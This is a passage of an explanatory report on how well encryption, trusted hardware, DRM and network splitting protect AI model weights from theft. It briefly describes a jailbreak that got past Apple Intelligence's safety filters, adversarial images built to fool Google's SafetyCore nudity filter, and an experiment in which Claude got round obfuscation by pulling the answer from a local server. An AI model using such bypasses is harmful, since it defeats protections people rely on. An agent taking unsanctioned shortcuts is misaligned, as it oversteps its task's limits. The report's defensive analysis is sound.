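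Weights may also leak from memory. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights from patterns in encrypted memory. The GPU's own memory is harder to tap because it sits in the same package as the processor, with no socket for an interposer. But according to *CloakLM*, the weights are unencrypted in that memory on both Hopper and Blackwell, NVIDIA's two recent generations, and the hardware only controls which code can read them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) had said that Blackwell would encrypt this memory, though no cloud provider then offered a suitably configured chip to test. *CloakLM* is more recent, so its account is probably safer to plan around.

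Chip makers accept that physical attacks work but say their products aren't meant to withstand them. Intel kept such attacks "out of scope" in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation. NVIDIA's threat model for model weights also excludes physical attacks, although the company advertises in *Confidential AI Solutions* that its technology keeps models on its GPUs confidential. That promise is reasonable if the machine is in a building the attacker can't enter, but much less reassuring if the attacker owns the building.

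TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* reports that in November 2026 AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of Versal, a family of chips for AI on edge devices. AMD's announcement is not a test of how well the chips resist tampering, but it suggests that the company leaves protection against physical attacks out of its server products because of cost and speed, not because no defence exists.

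### The console that lasted twelve years

Game consoles are the best evidence that hardware can resist attacks by its owner. They cost a few hundred dollars, sell in the millions and attract skilled hobbyists as well as pirates. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a talk about Microsoft's Xbox One, Chen (2019) said that people had modified every earlier console to play pirated games. At the time, nobody had done this to the Xbox One, which had been on sale for almost six years.

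Microsoft had learned from two failures. The original Xbox sent its secret startup code unencrypted over a fast internal connection, where simple custom hardware could read it. The Reset Glitch Hack defeated the Xbox 360. A glitch is a brief electrical disturbance that makes a processor skip an instruction or execute it incorrectly. *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024), a review of attacks on circuit boards, traces console modification chips to mistakes in security design and implementation, which suggests that better engineering could have prevented many of these attacks.

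For the Xbox One, Microsoft assumed that the owner would attack the hardware. *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018) quotes an old Microsoft rule that a computer is no longer yours if a bad guy has unrestricted physical access to it. The slides add, "We aspire to do more".

*Hacking the Xbox One*, a talk at the 2026 RE//verse conference, describes the console's security design and demonstrates its defeat. Each layer of software had its own protection and signature, and the keys changed from version to version. Breaking one version did not let an attacker decrypt later updates or games, so Microsoft could recover from a break in any of these layers. It could not recover from a break in the boot ROM, the first code the console runs, because that code is part of the silicon and cannot be updated. Microsoft therefore kept the boot ROM very small and hardened it heavily.

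Markus Gaasedelen broke the Xbox One's boot ROM in early 2026, more than twelve years after the console's launch. The method that had worked on the Xbox 360 was no longer possible (Schneier, 2026, *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*). Gaasedelen instead collapsed the processor's supply voltage for an instant, twice in a row. The first glitch skipped the code that sets up memory protection. The second disrupted a copying operation so that the processor jumped to data he controlled.

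The hacker who broke into the Xbox One could not see what its processor was doing, so he inferred the right moments to attack from its power use and other signals. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the number of restarts in his test campaigns at about 100,000 to several million. Microsoft can't patch the flaw, but TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* notes that the attack works only on the original model and is impractical for widespread use.

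AMD made the main chip in both the Xbox One and the servers that Mior attacks, and both rely on an AMD security processor, so the contrast between them is not simply a matter of one chip maker being better than another. The console's designers planned for an attacker with a soldering iron, whereas AMD's server designers relied on the data centre's guards to keep that attacker out. Microsoft also controlled the console's software and online service, so it could deliver fixes without waiting for dozens of BIOS suppliers. The console may also have resisted attack for so long partly because people had less reason to break it, since Microsoft let owners run their own programs in a separate developer mode.

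Twelve years of protection would be more than enough for most AI models, but an attack too difficult for widespread use is a greater threat to weights than to games. Each person who wants to play pirated games has to modify their own console, so a difficult modification limits piracy. A thief who extracts the weights from one machine can then copy the file, so a well-funded thief might be willing to spend months restarting a single device.

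### Breaks that nobody announces

All of these dates come from people who chose to publish. SGX.Fail warned that no one could know whether someone had already attacked Secret Network. Secret Network's developers estimated that 4% of the computers registered before they closed the gap were potentially vulnerable, but the estimate left out anyone who had prepared an attack without registering. SlySoft had kept its stolen disc keys secret for commercial reasons, and a government that extracted an attestation key would have even more reason to stay quiet.

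The record is also thin for systems that researchers cannot easily inspect. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieced together how NVIDIA's system works from scattered documents and experiments, because only one component was open source, and offered informed guesses about the parts that the researchers could not test. The lack of a published theft of a GPU's identity key is therefore weak evidence that nobody has stolen one, and researchers seldom publish failed attempts either.

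The Xbox One's record is probably more reliable, because pirates who broke a console would want to sell modifications or share games, which would attract attention. A thief who copied a model's weights could run them privately for years without giving anyone reason to suspect that the hardware had failed.

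## How much time does breakable protection buy?

Most of the protections that film studios and console makers relied on eventually failed, some within days and one after twelve years. A seller who expects its protection to be broken needs to know how much the time before then is worth.

### One unprotected copy

In 2002, Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft gave a reason to think breakable protection might be worth very little. Their paper, *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share copies, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. It assumed that some users will manage to copy anything widely distributed, that people will copy things if they can and want to, and that fast connections link them.

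DRM has to stop everybody, because once one expert puts an unprotected copy on the network, everyone else can download it without knowing anything about the protection.

DRM's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how fast copies spread. Biddle and colleagues argued that even sophisticated DRM would be ineffective if copies reached everyone instantly, while even weak DRM would work well if people shared only within small, isolated groups. They also thought stronger protection could reduce sales, because a legally bought song would have restrictions that a pirated copy doesn't.

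By "widely distributed" they meant sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous users. They expressly excluded military, industrial and personal secrets, and they expected less trouble with goods sold to corporations, which mostly try to obey the law. Their argument applies to a model inside a popular phone app, but it doesn't establish whether a model held by a handful of partners will leak.

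### A formula for delay

The darknet argument implies that a film will leak, but not when. In 2007 Princeton CITP modelled the contest over AACS, the encryption on Blu-ray and HD DVD discs, to estimate how much of a film's revenue the studio could collect before the leak.

The model covers only the revenue that depends on protection, which is what the studio would earn if AACS were unbreakable minus what it would earn if AACS had no effect. This revenue comes in fastest when a disc is released, and the rate then falls exponentially. L is the time constant, the time the rate takes to fall to about 37% of its starting level.

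An attacker compromises a new player every C days on average, at random intervals. The attacker can use that player to wipe out the remaining value of every disc already on sale. But doing so lets the licensing body blacklist the player, which protects future discs until the next compromise. If both sides play as well as they can, the studio keeps approximately this fraction of the revenue that depends on protection:

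C / (C + L)

The post leaves out the derivation, but the simplest case, in which the attacker uses each compromised player immediately, gives the same result. A disc that has been on sale for t days earns in proportion to e^(−t/L), and the chance that it is still safe is e^(−t/C). Integrating the product over all t and dividing by what an unbroken disc would earn gives C/(C + L).

Two months later, Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) guessed that attackers would need about three weeks to extract the keys from a new version of a software player. If a film's L is three months, or 13 weeks, the studio keeps 3/(3 + 13), or about 19%.

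Readers disputed the assumptions. One noticed that no title in the DVD top ten had been there for more than five weeks, and guessed that L was only two or three weeks. With an L of three weeks, the studio would keep half. Another pointed out that C was already zero for DVDs because anyone could break their encryption, yet the studios evidently still thought the encryption was worth having. The formula ignores the fact that many customers didn't bother to copy discs because it was too much trouble.

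Protection can also do more harm than good. The Princeton researchers could not play their own HD DVDs on their computers because AACS rejected the video cards.

### The same calculation for weights

Applying the formula to a model requires an estimate of how fast the model loses value. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If a model's value falls at the same rate, L is 12 months divided by the natural logarithm of 13, or about 4.7 months.

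The table shows the share the owner keeps for three values of C. Three weeks is the Princeton guess for software players, nine months is how long Gowdiak spent breaking PlayReady on Windows, and two years stands for a fairly good hardware defence.

| | L | C = 3 weeks | C = 9 months | C = 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 3 months | 19% | 75% | 89% |
| Model, cost falls 13-fold a year | 4.7 months | 13% | 66% | 84% |
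| Model, cost falls 5-fold a year | 7.5 months | 8% | 55% | 76% |

The last row is there because estimates of the fall in cost vary. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gave a range of 5- to 10-fold a year but warned that benchmarks may exaggerate the fall, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates for two mathematics tests that range from about 3-fold to about 25-fold a year. If costs fall more slowly, a model stays valuable for longer, so its owner loses more from a break after the same delay.

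Models that anyone can download provide another rough check. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best ones that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less. That seems roughly consistent with an L of 4.7 months, at which a model loses about 92% of its value in a year. But falling costs are only a proxy for lost value. Customers also pay for reliability and for software that fits their business, and those may hold their value longer than a benchmark score does.

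Some of the formula's assumptions don't hold for weights. A studio that releases hundreds of films can absorb an early break and blacklist the compromised player before the next batch. A developer may depend on one or two models and can't recall either after a leak. A long average time to a break also doesn't rule out an early one. If breaks come at random and take two years on average, there is about a 12% chance of one in the first three months.

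The formula also assumes that the attacker releases what they take, which a government stealing weights for its own use need not do.

Most importantly, the harm from misuse may not fade as revenue does. If criminals could do as much damage with a stolen model in its fifth year as in its first, L for that damage would be practically infinite, and the share prevented would be close to zero for any realistic C. Delay would still help if people used the time to prepare, for example by fixing the software the model could attack. A leak also adds less danger once anyone can download an equally capable model, but the overall danger is no lower if the free model can do the same damage.

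### What a few weeks were worth to game publishers

The best evidence on the value of delay comes from Denuvo, a program that publishers add to PC games to stop people from altering or copying them. Denuvo, owned by the security company Irdeto, ties a game to the customer's hardware, limits the number of activations and periodically contacts a server.

William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between 2014 and 2022. Steam doesn't publish sales, so he estimated them from user reviews and player counts. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that a crack in the first week cost a game about 20% of its revenue, while one after six weeks cost 5%. Heise's *Games* reports that after twelve weeks it made practically no difference whether the protection still worked.

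These figures fit the Princeton model surprisingly well. A fall from 20% to 5% in five or six weeks implies an L of about four weeks, and at that rate a crack after twelve weeks would cost only about 1% of revenue. The figures also suggest that about a fifth of these games' revenue depended on protection, since most customers apparently paid even when a free copy was available. The percentages in the table above are shares of this extra revenue, so a developer that keeps 13% of it hasn't lost 87% of its sales.

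Volckmann could not assign cracks at random, so the cracked games may have differed from the others in ways that also affected sales. But he found that pirates cracked expensive or well-reviewed games no faster than others, which rules out two obvious explanations. He advised publishers that they could drop Denuvo after twelve weeks at little cost and perhaps win back customers who dislike it. Some publishers do remove it, and Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* mentions reports that Denuvo charges them monthly, which would give them another reason to do so.

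### How Denuvo's delay disappeared

How long Denuvo's protection lasts has varied widely. Tom's Hardware reports that the first version, in 2014, lasted about a month, which was almost unheard of at the time. An upgrade then lasted about a year and a half, but by 2017 pirates were again releasing games on launch day. From 2020 to 2025 most Denuvo games stayed uncracked, apparently because only two people were trying to crack them. The time protection buys therefore depends on how many capable people are trying to break it as well as on how good it is, and a long period without cracks may end when one more person starts trying.

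In December 2025 a group called MKDev demonstrated a Denuvo bypass that used a hypervisor, a program that runs underneath Windows and controls how the hardware appears to Windows. The hypervisor intercepts Denuvo's checks and returns the expected results. Other people soon adapted the method to new games, and a bypass for *Resident Evil Requiem* appeared within an hour of its release.

Biddle and colleagues anticipated this kind of attack in 2002. They thought tying a program to one machine was easier than protecting a film, because the program doesn't have to hide a secret. But it works only if nobody can fake the machine's identity or easily edit out the code that checks it. The hypervisor gets past the checks by faking the answers. An anonymous cracker called voices38 removes the checks from the game, which takes longer. Flores reported in *A Denuvo Game From 2026 Has Been Fully Cracked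 By Pirates* that voices38 had done this to *Requiem* 41 days after its launch.

By Volckmann's figures, a crack after 41 days would cost the publisher about 5% of revenue, and a bypass on the first day would cost up to 20%. The real loss from the bypass is probably smaller, because players have to turn off several Windows security features and give a stranger's program complete control of their PC, which many won't do to save the price of a game. That risk wouldn't deter someone stealing a model's weights, because they can use a spare computer.

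Full cracks have sped up as well. In September 2026 Notebookcheck reported that voices38 had released five in about 24 hours and that another cracker had made one for *Far Cry 5*. Later that month Denuvo sued voices38 in California over 26 games, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026).

The lawsuit slowed some pirates down but did not stop its main target, voices38. Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, reported that DenuvOwO, a group that released hypervisor bypasses, shut down after Denuvo's owner went to court to identify voices38. According to Sobiraj (2026), in *Denuvo versus voices38*, Reddit refused to hand over any information, and neither Discord nor Valve, which runs Steam, had anything that identified the cracker. In late November Denuvo asked the court for more time, until 15 March, and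 voices38 was still releasing cracks.

### Is AI shortening the time to a break?

Much of the work of breaking software protection is reading unfamiliar code, which AI models now do well. In *The Defensive Stack Is Exposed*, the security firm TrustedSec describes using them to study five commercial products that protect company computers. The models mapped and summarised the code, a person checked their conclusions, and work that had taken skilled reverse engineers weeks took days. This is one firm's account of its own work, and the products were security tools rather than DRM.

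Even so, a similar speedup would matter a great deal for weights. If AI made a nine-month break seven times faster, C would fall to about five and a half weeks. With an L of 4.7 months, the owner's share would drop from 66% to 22%.

Obfuscation still slows AI models down. Elastic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on programs obfuscated with a tool called Tigress. The model could undo various levels of obfuscation, but the heaviest made the analysis far slower and more expensive. Elastic also found it cheap and quick to develop defences aimed at AI, such as code that fills the model's limited working memory or leads it to take a wrong shortcut. Attackers will presumably adapt to these tricks, as they did to earlier ones.

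Salim (2026), a researcher at Quarkslab, gave AI agents a series of increasingly well-protected programs and asked them to recover the text hidden inside. Quarkslab's *Defeating AI-assisted reverse engineering* describes how Claude, after repeatedly failing to work out the protected code, noticed that the server the program talked to was running on the same computer and took the answer from there. Human attackers have usually looked for a way around the protection too, and the experiment shows that an agent may do so without being told to. A real attacker would rarely find the developer's server on the same machine, so the experiment doesn't show that the obfuscation was weak.

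AI can also find mathematical flaws in cryptographic methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing data that is meant to withstand quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

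Nobody was using HAWK to protect real data. The same model improved an attack on a version of AES with seven rounds instead of ten, but the full cipher that protects discs and model files is still secure. Ciphers that few experts have examined are at greater risk. Anthropic expects AI to find weaknesses in some of these, and a manufacturer's private cipher, like the one on DVDs, would be an obvious candidate.

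AI will probably speed up attacks on hardware less than attacks on software. A model can help plan an experiment or interpret its results, but someone still has to open the machine and may have to restart it many thousands of times, as with the Xbox One.

Faster AI progress also shortens L, because newer models overtake a stolen one sooner. If C and L both halved, the owner would keep the same share of revenue. A shorter L doesn't help with misuse, however, because a stolen model can do the same damage after better ones appear. A shorter C also leaves less time to prepare for that damage.

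## How well do tools that encrypt AI models on phones and other devices work?

Many developers ship the AI model inside a phone app as an ordinary file, so someone who wants to take it often has no defence to defeat, unlike a pirate cracking a game protected by Denuvo. Developers who want to protect the model usually use a model-encryption tool, a product or operating-system feature that stores the model encrypted and decrypts it on the device for use.

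These tools stop people from extracting a model by downloading an app and searching its files. They do much less against someone who runs the app on a phone they control, although extracting the model that way can take a lot of manual work.

### From the build to the first answer

An ordinary program reaches a phone as instructions for its processor, but a model usually arrives as a data file containing the weights and a description of the layers. A separate program, called an inference engine, reads the file and does the calculations. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) explains that most developers choose from a few, mostly open-source engines. An engine has to be tuned to each type of hardware, so writing a new one is rarely worthwhile.

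When the developer builds the app, the encryption tool encrypts the finished model file with a content key and puts the result in the app or on a server from which the app can download it. When the user opens the app, the tool gets the key from a server or from a hiding place in the app, sometimes using white-box techniques to conceal it. The tool then decrypts the file into memory and passes it to the inference engine.

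Once an encrypted model has been decrypted in memory, it is regular plaintext, and the engine treats it like any other model. *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes Samsung's Knox, which encrypts models with AES, as working this way.

The attacker probably knows the format of the decrypted model and can predict when it will appear in memory. A phone's owner can install software that interrupts an app when the app calls a particular function. Because most engines that run models are open source, Guyomard and colleagues consider it relatively easy to find the function that loads a model and copy what the app passes to it.

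Encryption adds very little delay. On a Pixel 6 phone, Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1-megabyte model in 0.02 seconds, so speed doesn't explain why some developers leave small models unprotected.

### The first large count

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) made the first large study of how apps protect their models, *Mind Your Weight(s)*. They collected 46,753 popular Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. They scanned each app for the software libraries that run models, and then for the model files.

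To tell whether a file was encrypted, the scanner measured its entropy, which is high when every byte value is about equally common:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the file's bytes with the value i. If all 256 values are equally common, H is 8. In the largest store, unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5, while encrypted ones scored very close to 8. The researchers set the threshold at 7.99 and excluded compressed files, which also score highly.

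The scanner found 1,468 apps that ran models on the phone, and 602 of them (41%) left those models unprotected. Anyone could get the unprotected models by downloading the app and unpacking it. Only 26% of the apps from Google Play protected their models, compared with 59% and 66% in the Chinese stores. One reason may be that many Chinese apps used models bought from SenseTime, a company whose software can encrypt them.

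Sun and colleagues then tried to recover the protected models. They used simple methods to show what a knowledgeable but not especially skilled thief could do. They ran each app on their own phone and searched its memory for anything that looked like a model.

The researchers chose 82 models, got 29 of them to run, and recovered 18. The paper reports a 66% success rate, but 18 is 62% of the 29 that ran and 22% of all 82. The 62% figure is the better measure of the encryption, because most of the models they failed to recover never ran. Some apps required a phone number from a particular region or a local bank account before they would use the model, which stopped the researchers but would not stop a thief who already had an account.

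Most of the recovered models came from memory that the app had finished using but had not erased. Erasing that memory promptly would have given the attacker less time to copy them.

Extra layers of encryption didn't help much. One lending app encrypted each of its models and then encrypted the bundle containing them, but the researchers still found the models decrypted in memory. Another app also encrypted the code that did the decrypting. This defeated the researchers' usual method, but they found the model by copying a larger part of the app's memory. A third app, which detected malware, left its model unencrypted and encrypted the list of features the model used as inputs, on the theory that nobody could use the model without the list. The researchers recovered the list too.

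Many apps also shared models. The 18 recovered models appeared in 347 apps, and one SenseTime model, which checks whether a camera is pointed at a live person, was in 81. A thief could therefore steal a shared model from whichever app was easiest to run, much as the people who broke DVD encryption needed only one careless player manufacturer.

### What the vendors sell

SenseTime and its competitor Face++ sell app developers a package containing encrypted models and the software to run them. The package checks the developer's licence before it decrypts anything. Sun and colleagues reported that Face++ charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for an offline licence, which allowed a company to use the models on any number of devices without contacting Face++. An online licence cost $10,000 for up to 10,000 devices, each of which had to authenticate itself first.

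Developers usually leave the licence file unprotected in the app, so another company could copy it and use the vendor's package for free without breaking any encryption. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which different companies' apps used the same licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies. They thought much of this sharing was probably illegal. An online licence is harder to abuse because the vendor can count the devices using it, just as a streaming service can see which devices request keys.

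Other tools disguise the model instead of encrypting it. Tencent's NCNN removes the readable text from a model file, and Xiaomi's MACE turns the model into program code. Both methods make the model harder to understand, but Sun and colleagues point out that a thief can still use it. *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called REDLC that turns a compiled program back into a model that a thief can retrain.

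Few independent tests have measured how well commercial tools resist theft. The best evidence is for SenseTime. Sun and colleagues recovered 11 of the 16 SenseTime models they got to run. Nayan and colleagues list Samsung's Knox among the tools they could reproduce, which suggests that it works as described but doesn't show how long it would resist theft. Their speed measurements are for a different, open-source tool.

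Sun and colleagues told 12 companies, including Google, Facebook and Tencent, that their models had leaked. Of the five that responded, one had not encrypted its models and hadn't realised they could leak, and two said they had no practical way to protect theirs. One of those two was waiting for phone hardware that could do it securely.

Putting the whole model in a phone's TEE might protect it, but Sun and colleagues note that code there can't easily use the phone's graphics processor. Of the apps with models, 54% used that processor to speed them up. Some researchers have therefore tried putting only part of the network in the TEE.

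### Did protection improve?

Nayan and colleagues repeated the scan with about 210,000 Android app packages from 2020 onwards. They found 16,500 models, about 3,000 of them distinct. Of all the models, 49% had no protection, but the share was 34% when each distinct model was counted only once.

These percentages are of models, while the earlier study's 41% is of apps, so comparing them can't show whether protection got better or worse between the two studies. But Nayan and colleagues report that the unprotected share rose over the four years they covered, even though more tools became available.

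They suspect part of the problem is that most tools work only with one vendor's products. Academic tools mostly support TensorFlow, Google's software for building and running models, but only about 7% of the models in the collection were pure TensorFlow.

The researchers also tried the earlier team's memory-searching program on protected models, with a very different result. The program worked with two file formats, which only 27 distinct encrypted models used. The researchers picked ten of these at random and recovered no complete, usable model. Some apps wouldn't run with the monitoring software attached, others never used their model during the test, and some, as before, asked for a local phone number or bank account. The program also had trouble finding where a model began and ended in memory.

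The two studies suggest that stealing protected models takes separate work on each app. This protects well against someone who wants to collect thousands of models automatically, but much less well when a model is valuable enough for a thief to spend weeks on one app. Most of the obstacles behind the ten failures had nothing to do with encryption, so those failures don't show that the encryption was strong.

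DeMistify, a tool published in 2024, automates more of the work. It finds the parts of an app that prepare a model's inputs and run it, so that a thief can reuse those parts along with the model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeMistify could reuse models from 1,250 of 1,511 apps, or 83%. Some of those models presumably had no protection, so this is not a success rate against encryption. But it shows that a thief can often use a model without fully understanding it, as with code lifting.

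The 2024 scan appears to be the latest of its size. In July 2026, Huang and colleagues still considered model theft "far from trivial" when developers use their own encryption and engines. Such theft may become easier as AI speeds up reading unfamiliar code and adapting tools to new file formats.

### SafetyCore: an unencrypted security feature

Google introduced SafetyCore, an Android system service, in November 2024. When someone receives a picture in Google Messages, a model on the phone checks it for nudity. If the model finds any, the app blurs the picture and shows a warning. Because the model runs on the phone, Google doesn't have to see people's private pictures, but anyone who wants to evade the model can get a copy of it.

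Guyomard and colleagues, who work for the French company Skyld AI, found the model by searching the files that the service had downloaded to a Pixel 6. Google hadn't encrypted the model. It was in a standard Google format, which the researchers recognised from a short marker near the start of the file.

The file was in a form meant only for running the model, and the researchers wanted to calculate how small changes to a picture would affect the result. To save space, Google had also rounded the weights to 8-bit whole numbers, a process called quantization. The file contains two further numbers, a scale s and an offset z, which allow anyone to recover each original weight w approximately from its rounded version q:

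w ≈ s(q − z)

For example, if s is 0.02 and z is 10, a weight of 1.007 becomes 60 in the file, and the formula turns 60 back into 1.00. The researchers used an existing tool to convert the whole model back this way and saw no significant difference from the original.

They then worked out what the model's outputs meant. The model took a 224 by 224 pixel picture and gave four scores. When they tried explicit pictures, some scores rose above 0.5, while the scores for harmless pictures stayed below 0.5.

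An attacker who has an image model's weights can use them to design pictures that fool it. In training, a developer repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the model's errors smaller. The attacker can instead leave the weights alone and adjust a picture's pixels to make the error larger. If each change is very small, the picture can look the same to a person but still fool the model.

The researchers altered three harmless pictures in this way and sent them to an Android phone, where Google Messages blurred all three. The researchers say the same method can stop the app from blurring an explicit picture, but they did not publish an example for ethical reasons.

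The researchers conclude that an attacker could bypass the filter completely, because every Android device uses the same model. Three pictures are thin evidence for such a broad claim. The attack also needs an image format that preserves every pixel, since JPEG compression would remove some of the changes. The altered pictures may also stop working when Google updates the model. Still, the researchers got the weights, and the app on a real phone responded to the pictures as intended.

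Stealing SafetyCore's model costs Google little compared with what a studio loses when a film is stolen, because Google gives the service away. But the theft makes the service less reliable for the people it protects. Sun and colleagues worried about this in 2020 because many of the models they studied checked customers' identities for banks and lenders. Encryption would have made SafetyCore's model harder to find. However, an attacker needs to extract the model only once to prepare pictures that fool it on everyone else's phones, so a few weeks of extra work might not be much of a deterrent.

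### Apple's Core ML: a hidden key and a usable model

Apple has built model encryption into Core ML, its system for running models in apps. *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* (Pastuszak, 2026) describes how it works. Apple's development software encrypts the model using AES with a 128-bit key and uploads the key to Apple. The phone downloads the key when a customer first opens the app. FairPlay, Apple's DRM system, handles both the download and the decryption.

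Pastuszak, a security consultant, worked out the structure of Apple's encrypted file but could not decrypt it without the key. He saw that the phone's request to Apple included the model's name and a developer identifier. He wondered whether he could change the request to make Apple send the key in a usable form, but heavy obfuscation hid how the phone created its requests. Similar obfuscation protected the copy of the key that the phone keeps.

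He then attached a debugger to the running app instead of trying to get the key. This let him give the model his own inputs and change its predictions. He called the method "ugly", but it allowed him to use another company's encrypted model without that company's cooperation.

FairPlay therefore prevented key extraction in this test, but it didn't stop the phone's owner from running the model. The owner can still train a substitute on the model's answers, but can't easily put the original in a competing product, because it depends on the phone and the app. As with device binding, this protection may be enough for a developer who mainly fears that a competitor will copy the file.

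Pastuszak does not report trying to copy the decrypted weights from memory. His results are evidence that FairPlay hides keys well, but a developer can't tell from them whether a memory search like the one Sun and colleagues carried out on Android would recover the weights.

An attacker may also be able to attack a model in an iPhone app by studying the app's Android version. Huang and colleagues describe earlier research by Hu and others, who used this method. Encrypting a model for iPhones achieves very little if the developer ships a similar one unprotected on Android.

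### Apple Intelligence: filters and weights

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, includes a small language model on the device and a larger one in Apple's cloud. In 2025 somebody published decrypted copies of the safety files for Apple Intelligence. In *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters*, a discussion on the forum Tildes, one reader first wondered whether the files were the models Apple used to find illegal content on people's devices, then added a correction saying they were for the assistant.

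The published files were filters for the assistant, not the weights of its language model. *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, by researchers at RSAC, the company behind the RSA security conference, says that Apple seems to pass all of the language model's input and output through such filters. Someone who has the decrypted filters can study what they block and look for wording that gets through, but can't use them to run the language model on another computer or retrain it.

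The RSAC researchers got past the filters a different way, by combining nonsense-looking text that steers a language model with a trick for writing words backwards so that the filters did not recognise them. This worked on 76 of 100 random prompts. Apple strengthened its defences in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. The attack made the model misbehave but did not reveal its weights. As far as RSAC could determine, users and apps cannot read the weights directly and have to go through Apple's interface.

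The weights are on the device. In *Can I delete two cryptex files associated with Apple Intelligence*, a customer listed a 1.5-gigabyte disk image whose name suggests that it contains a language model with 3 billion weights. But nobody appears to have published a usable copy of the weights taken from an Apple device.

There may have been an easier way to get the weights. Apple let developers train adapters, small sets of additional weights that specialise the language model for a task. According to Apple, developers could do this on a Mac with at least 32 gigabytes of memory or on a Linux machine with a graphics processor. Training an adapter normally requires running the model it will modify, so the training kit presumably included the model in some usable form. If it did, a developer could have studied the weights on an ordinary Linux computer without breaking into an iPhone. Apple no longer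 supports adapters as of version 27 of its operating systems, according to a reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on its developer forum. The reply gives no reason.

### Gemini Nano: weights that anyone could copy

The weights of at least one large company's on-device language model are public. In 2024 people found Gemini Nano, Google's small language model, in a test version of the Chrome browser. *Gemini Nano Extracted from Chrome Canary Version 128.0.6557.0*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives the file's location on a Windows PC and instructions for running it with Google's own software. Another user of the site, wave-on-discord, uploaded a 1.78-gigabyte copy for anyone to download, under the title *gemini-nano*.

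Chrome had saved the weights as an ordinary file, so "extracting" them only required copying it. The case is therefore no evidence of how well encryption would have protected them.

Google does not seem to have treated the copying as a disaster. By May 2026 Chrome was downloading Gemini Nano to desktop computers by default, in a file with the same name, according to Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026). The controversy was about a file of several gigabytes that people hadn't asked for, and Google responded by adding a setting to delete it. Google's most capable models stay in data centres, so letting people copy this one would probably do it little harm.

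Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* says that the company updates Gemini Nano regularly and that the browser checks for a new version when it starts. These updates have no effect on the copies that people uploaded in 2024.

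## Can the weights themselves be altered so that a stolen copy is useless?

Encrypting a model file still leaves ordinary weights in memory while the model runs. Several research groups have tried to make those weights of little use to anyone who copies them. The developer ships a network that gives good answers only with something the thief lacks, such as a secret key, a particular chip or a missing part of the network. White-box lookup tables would make a model far too large, so these methods use changes that add less overhead.

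Most of this research concerns fine-tuned models, which a company makes by training a published model further on its own data. A thief can usually download the same published model, and many of the attacks depend on comparing it with the stolen one.

### Hiding part of the network

*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that running a whole network inside a TEE can make it up to 50 times slower. Designers have therefore split networks, running a small part in the TEE and the rest on the graphics processor, where the device's owner can read it. They assumed that the exposed part would help a thief no more than querying the model would.

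Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption on five kinds of split. Their thief took a published model with the same architecture, copied the exposed weights into it and trained it on the real model's answers. The thief could make fewer than 1% as many queries as there were training examples. The table gives the accuracy of the stolen copies for ResNet18, an image network, on a standard set of pictures in ten categories.

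| What the TEE hides | Accuracy of the stolen copy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96% |
| First four layers | 94% |
| A random 20% of layers | 93% |
| Simple non-linear steps, with the other layers scrambled | 92% |
| Largest 1% of weights | 90% |
| Last layer | 88% |
| Whole network | 20% |

Hiding a fifth of the layers lowered the thief's accuracy by only three percentage points. Hiding more would help, but Zhang and colleagues found no rule for how much is enough, so a developer would have to attack its own model to find out. With AlexNet, an older image network, they hid layers starting from the output end. On two image datasets they had to hide the entire network to match full protection, while on two others hiding 39% of the computation was enough.

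The splits failed because fine-tuning had changed weights throughout the network, so the exposed part also contained some of what the company had taught the model. Language models may be even harder to split. *SecureInfer* (2025) notes that these models spread sensitive information across many layers instead of arranging it in a clear hierarchy.

Zhang and colleagues proposed splitting the network before training it. Their design, TEESlice, leaves the published model unchanged outside the TEE and trains small private additions that stay inside, so the exposed weights are ones anybody could have downloaded. The stolen ResNet18 copy reached only 31%, and the TEE did less than a tenth as much computation as with the earlier splits. But a developer that trained its whole model privately has no public part to leave outside.

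For language models, the private additions are usually adapters. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *AegisGuard* that keeping all of them in the TEE caused too much delay, because data constantly had to move in and out. They proposed hiding only the most sensitive adapters, so the developer must again judge correctly which parts a thief could do without.

### What a scrambled matrix gives away

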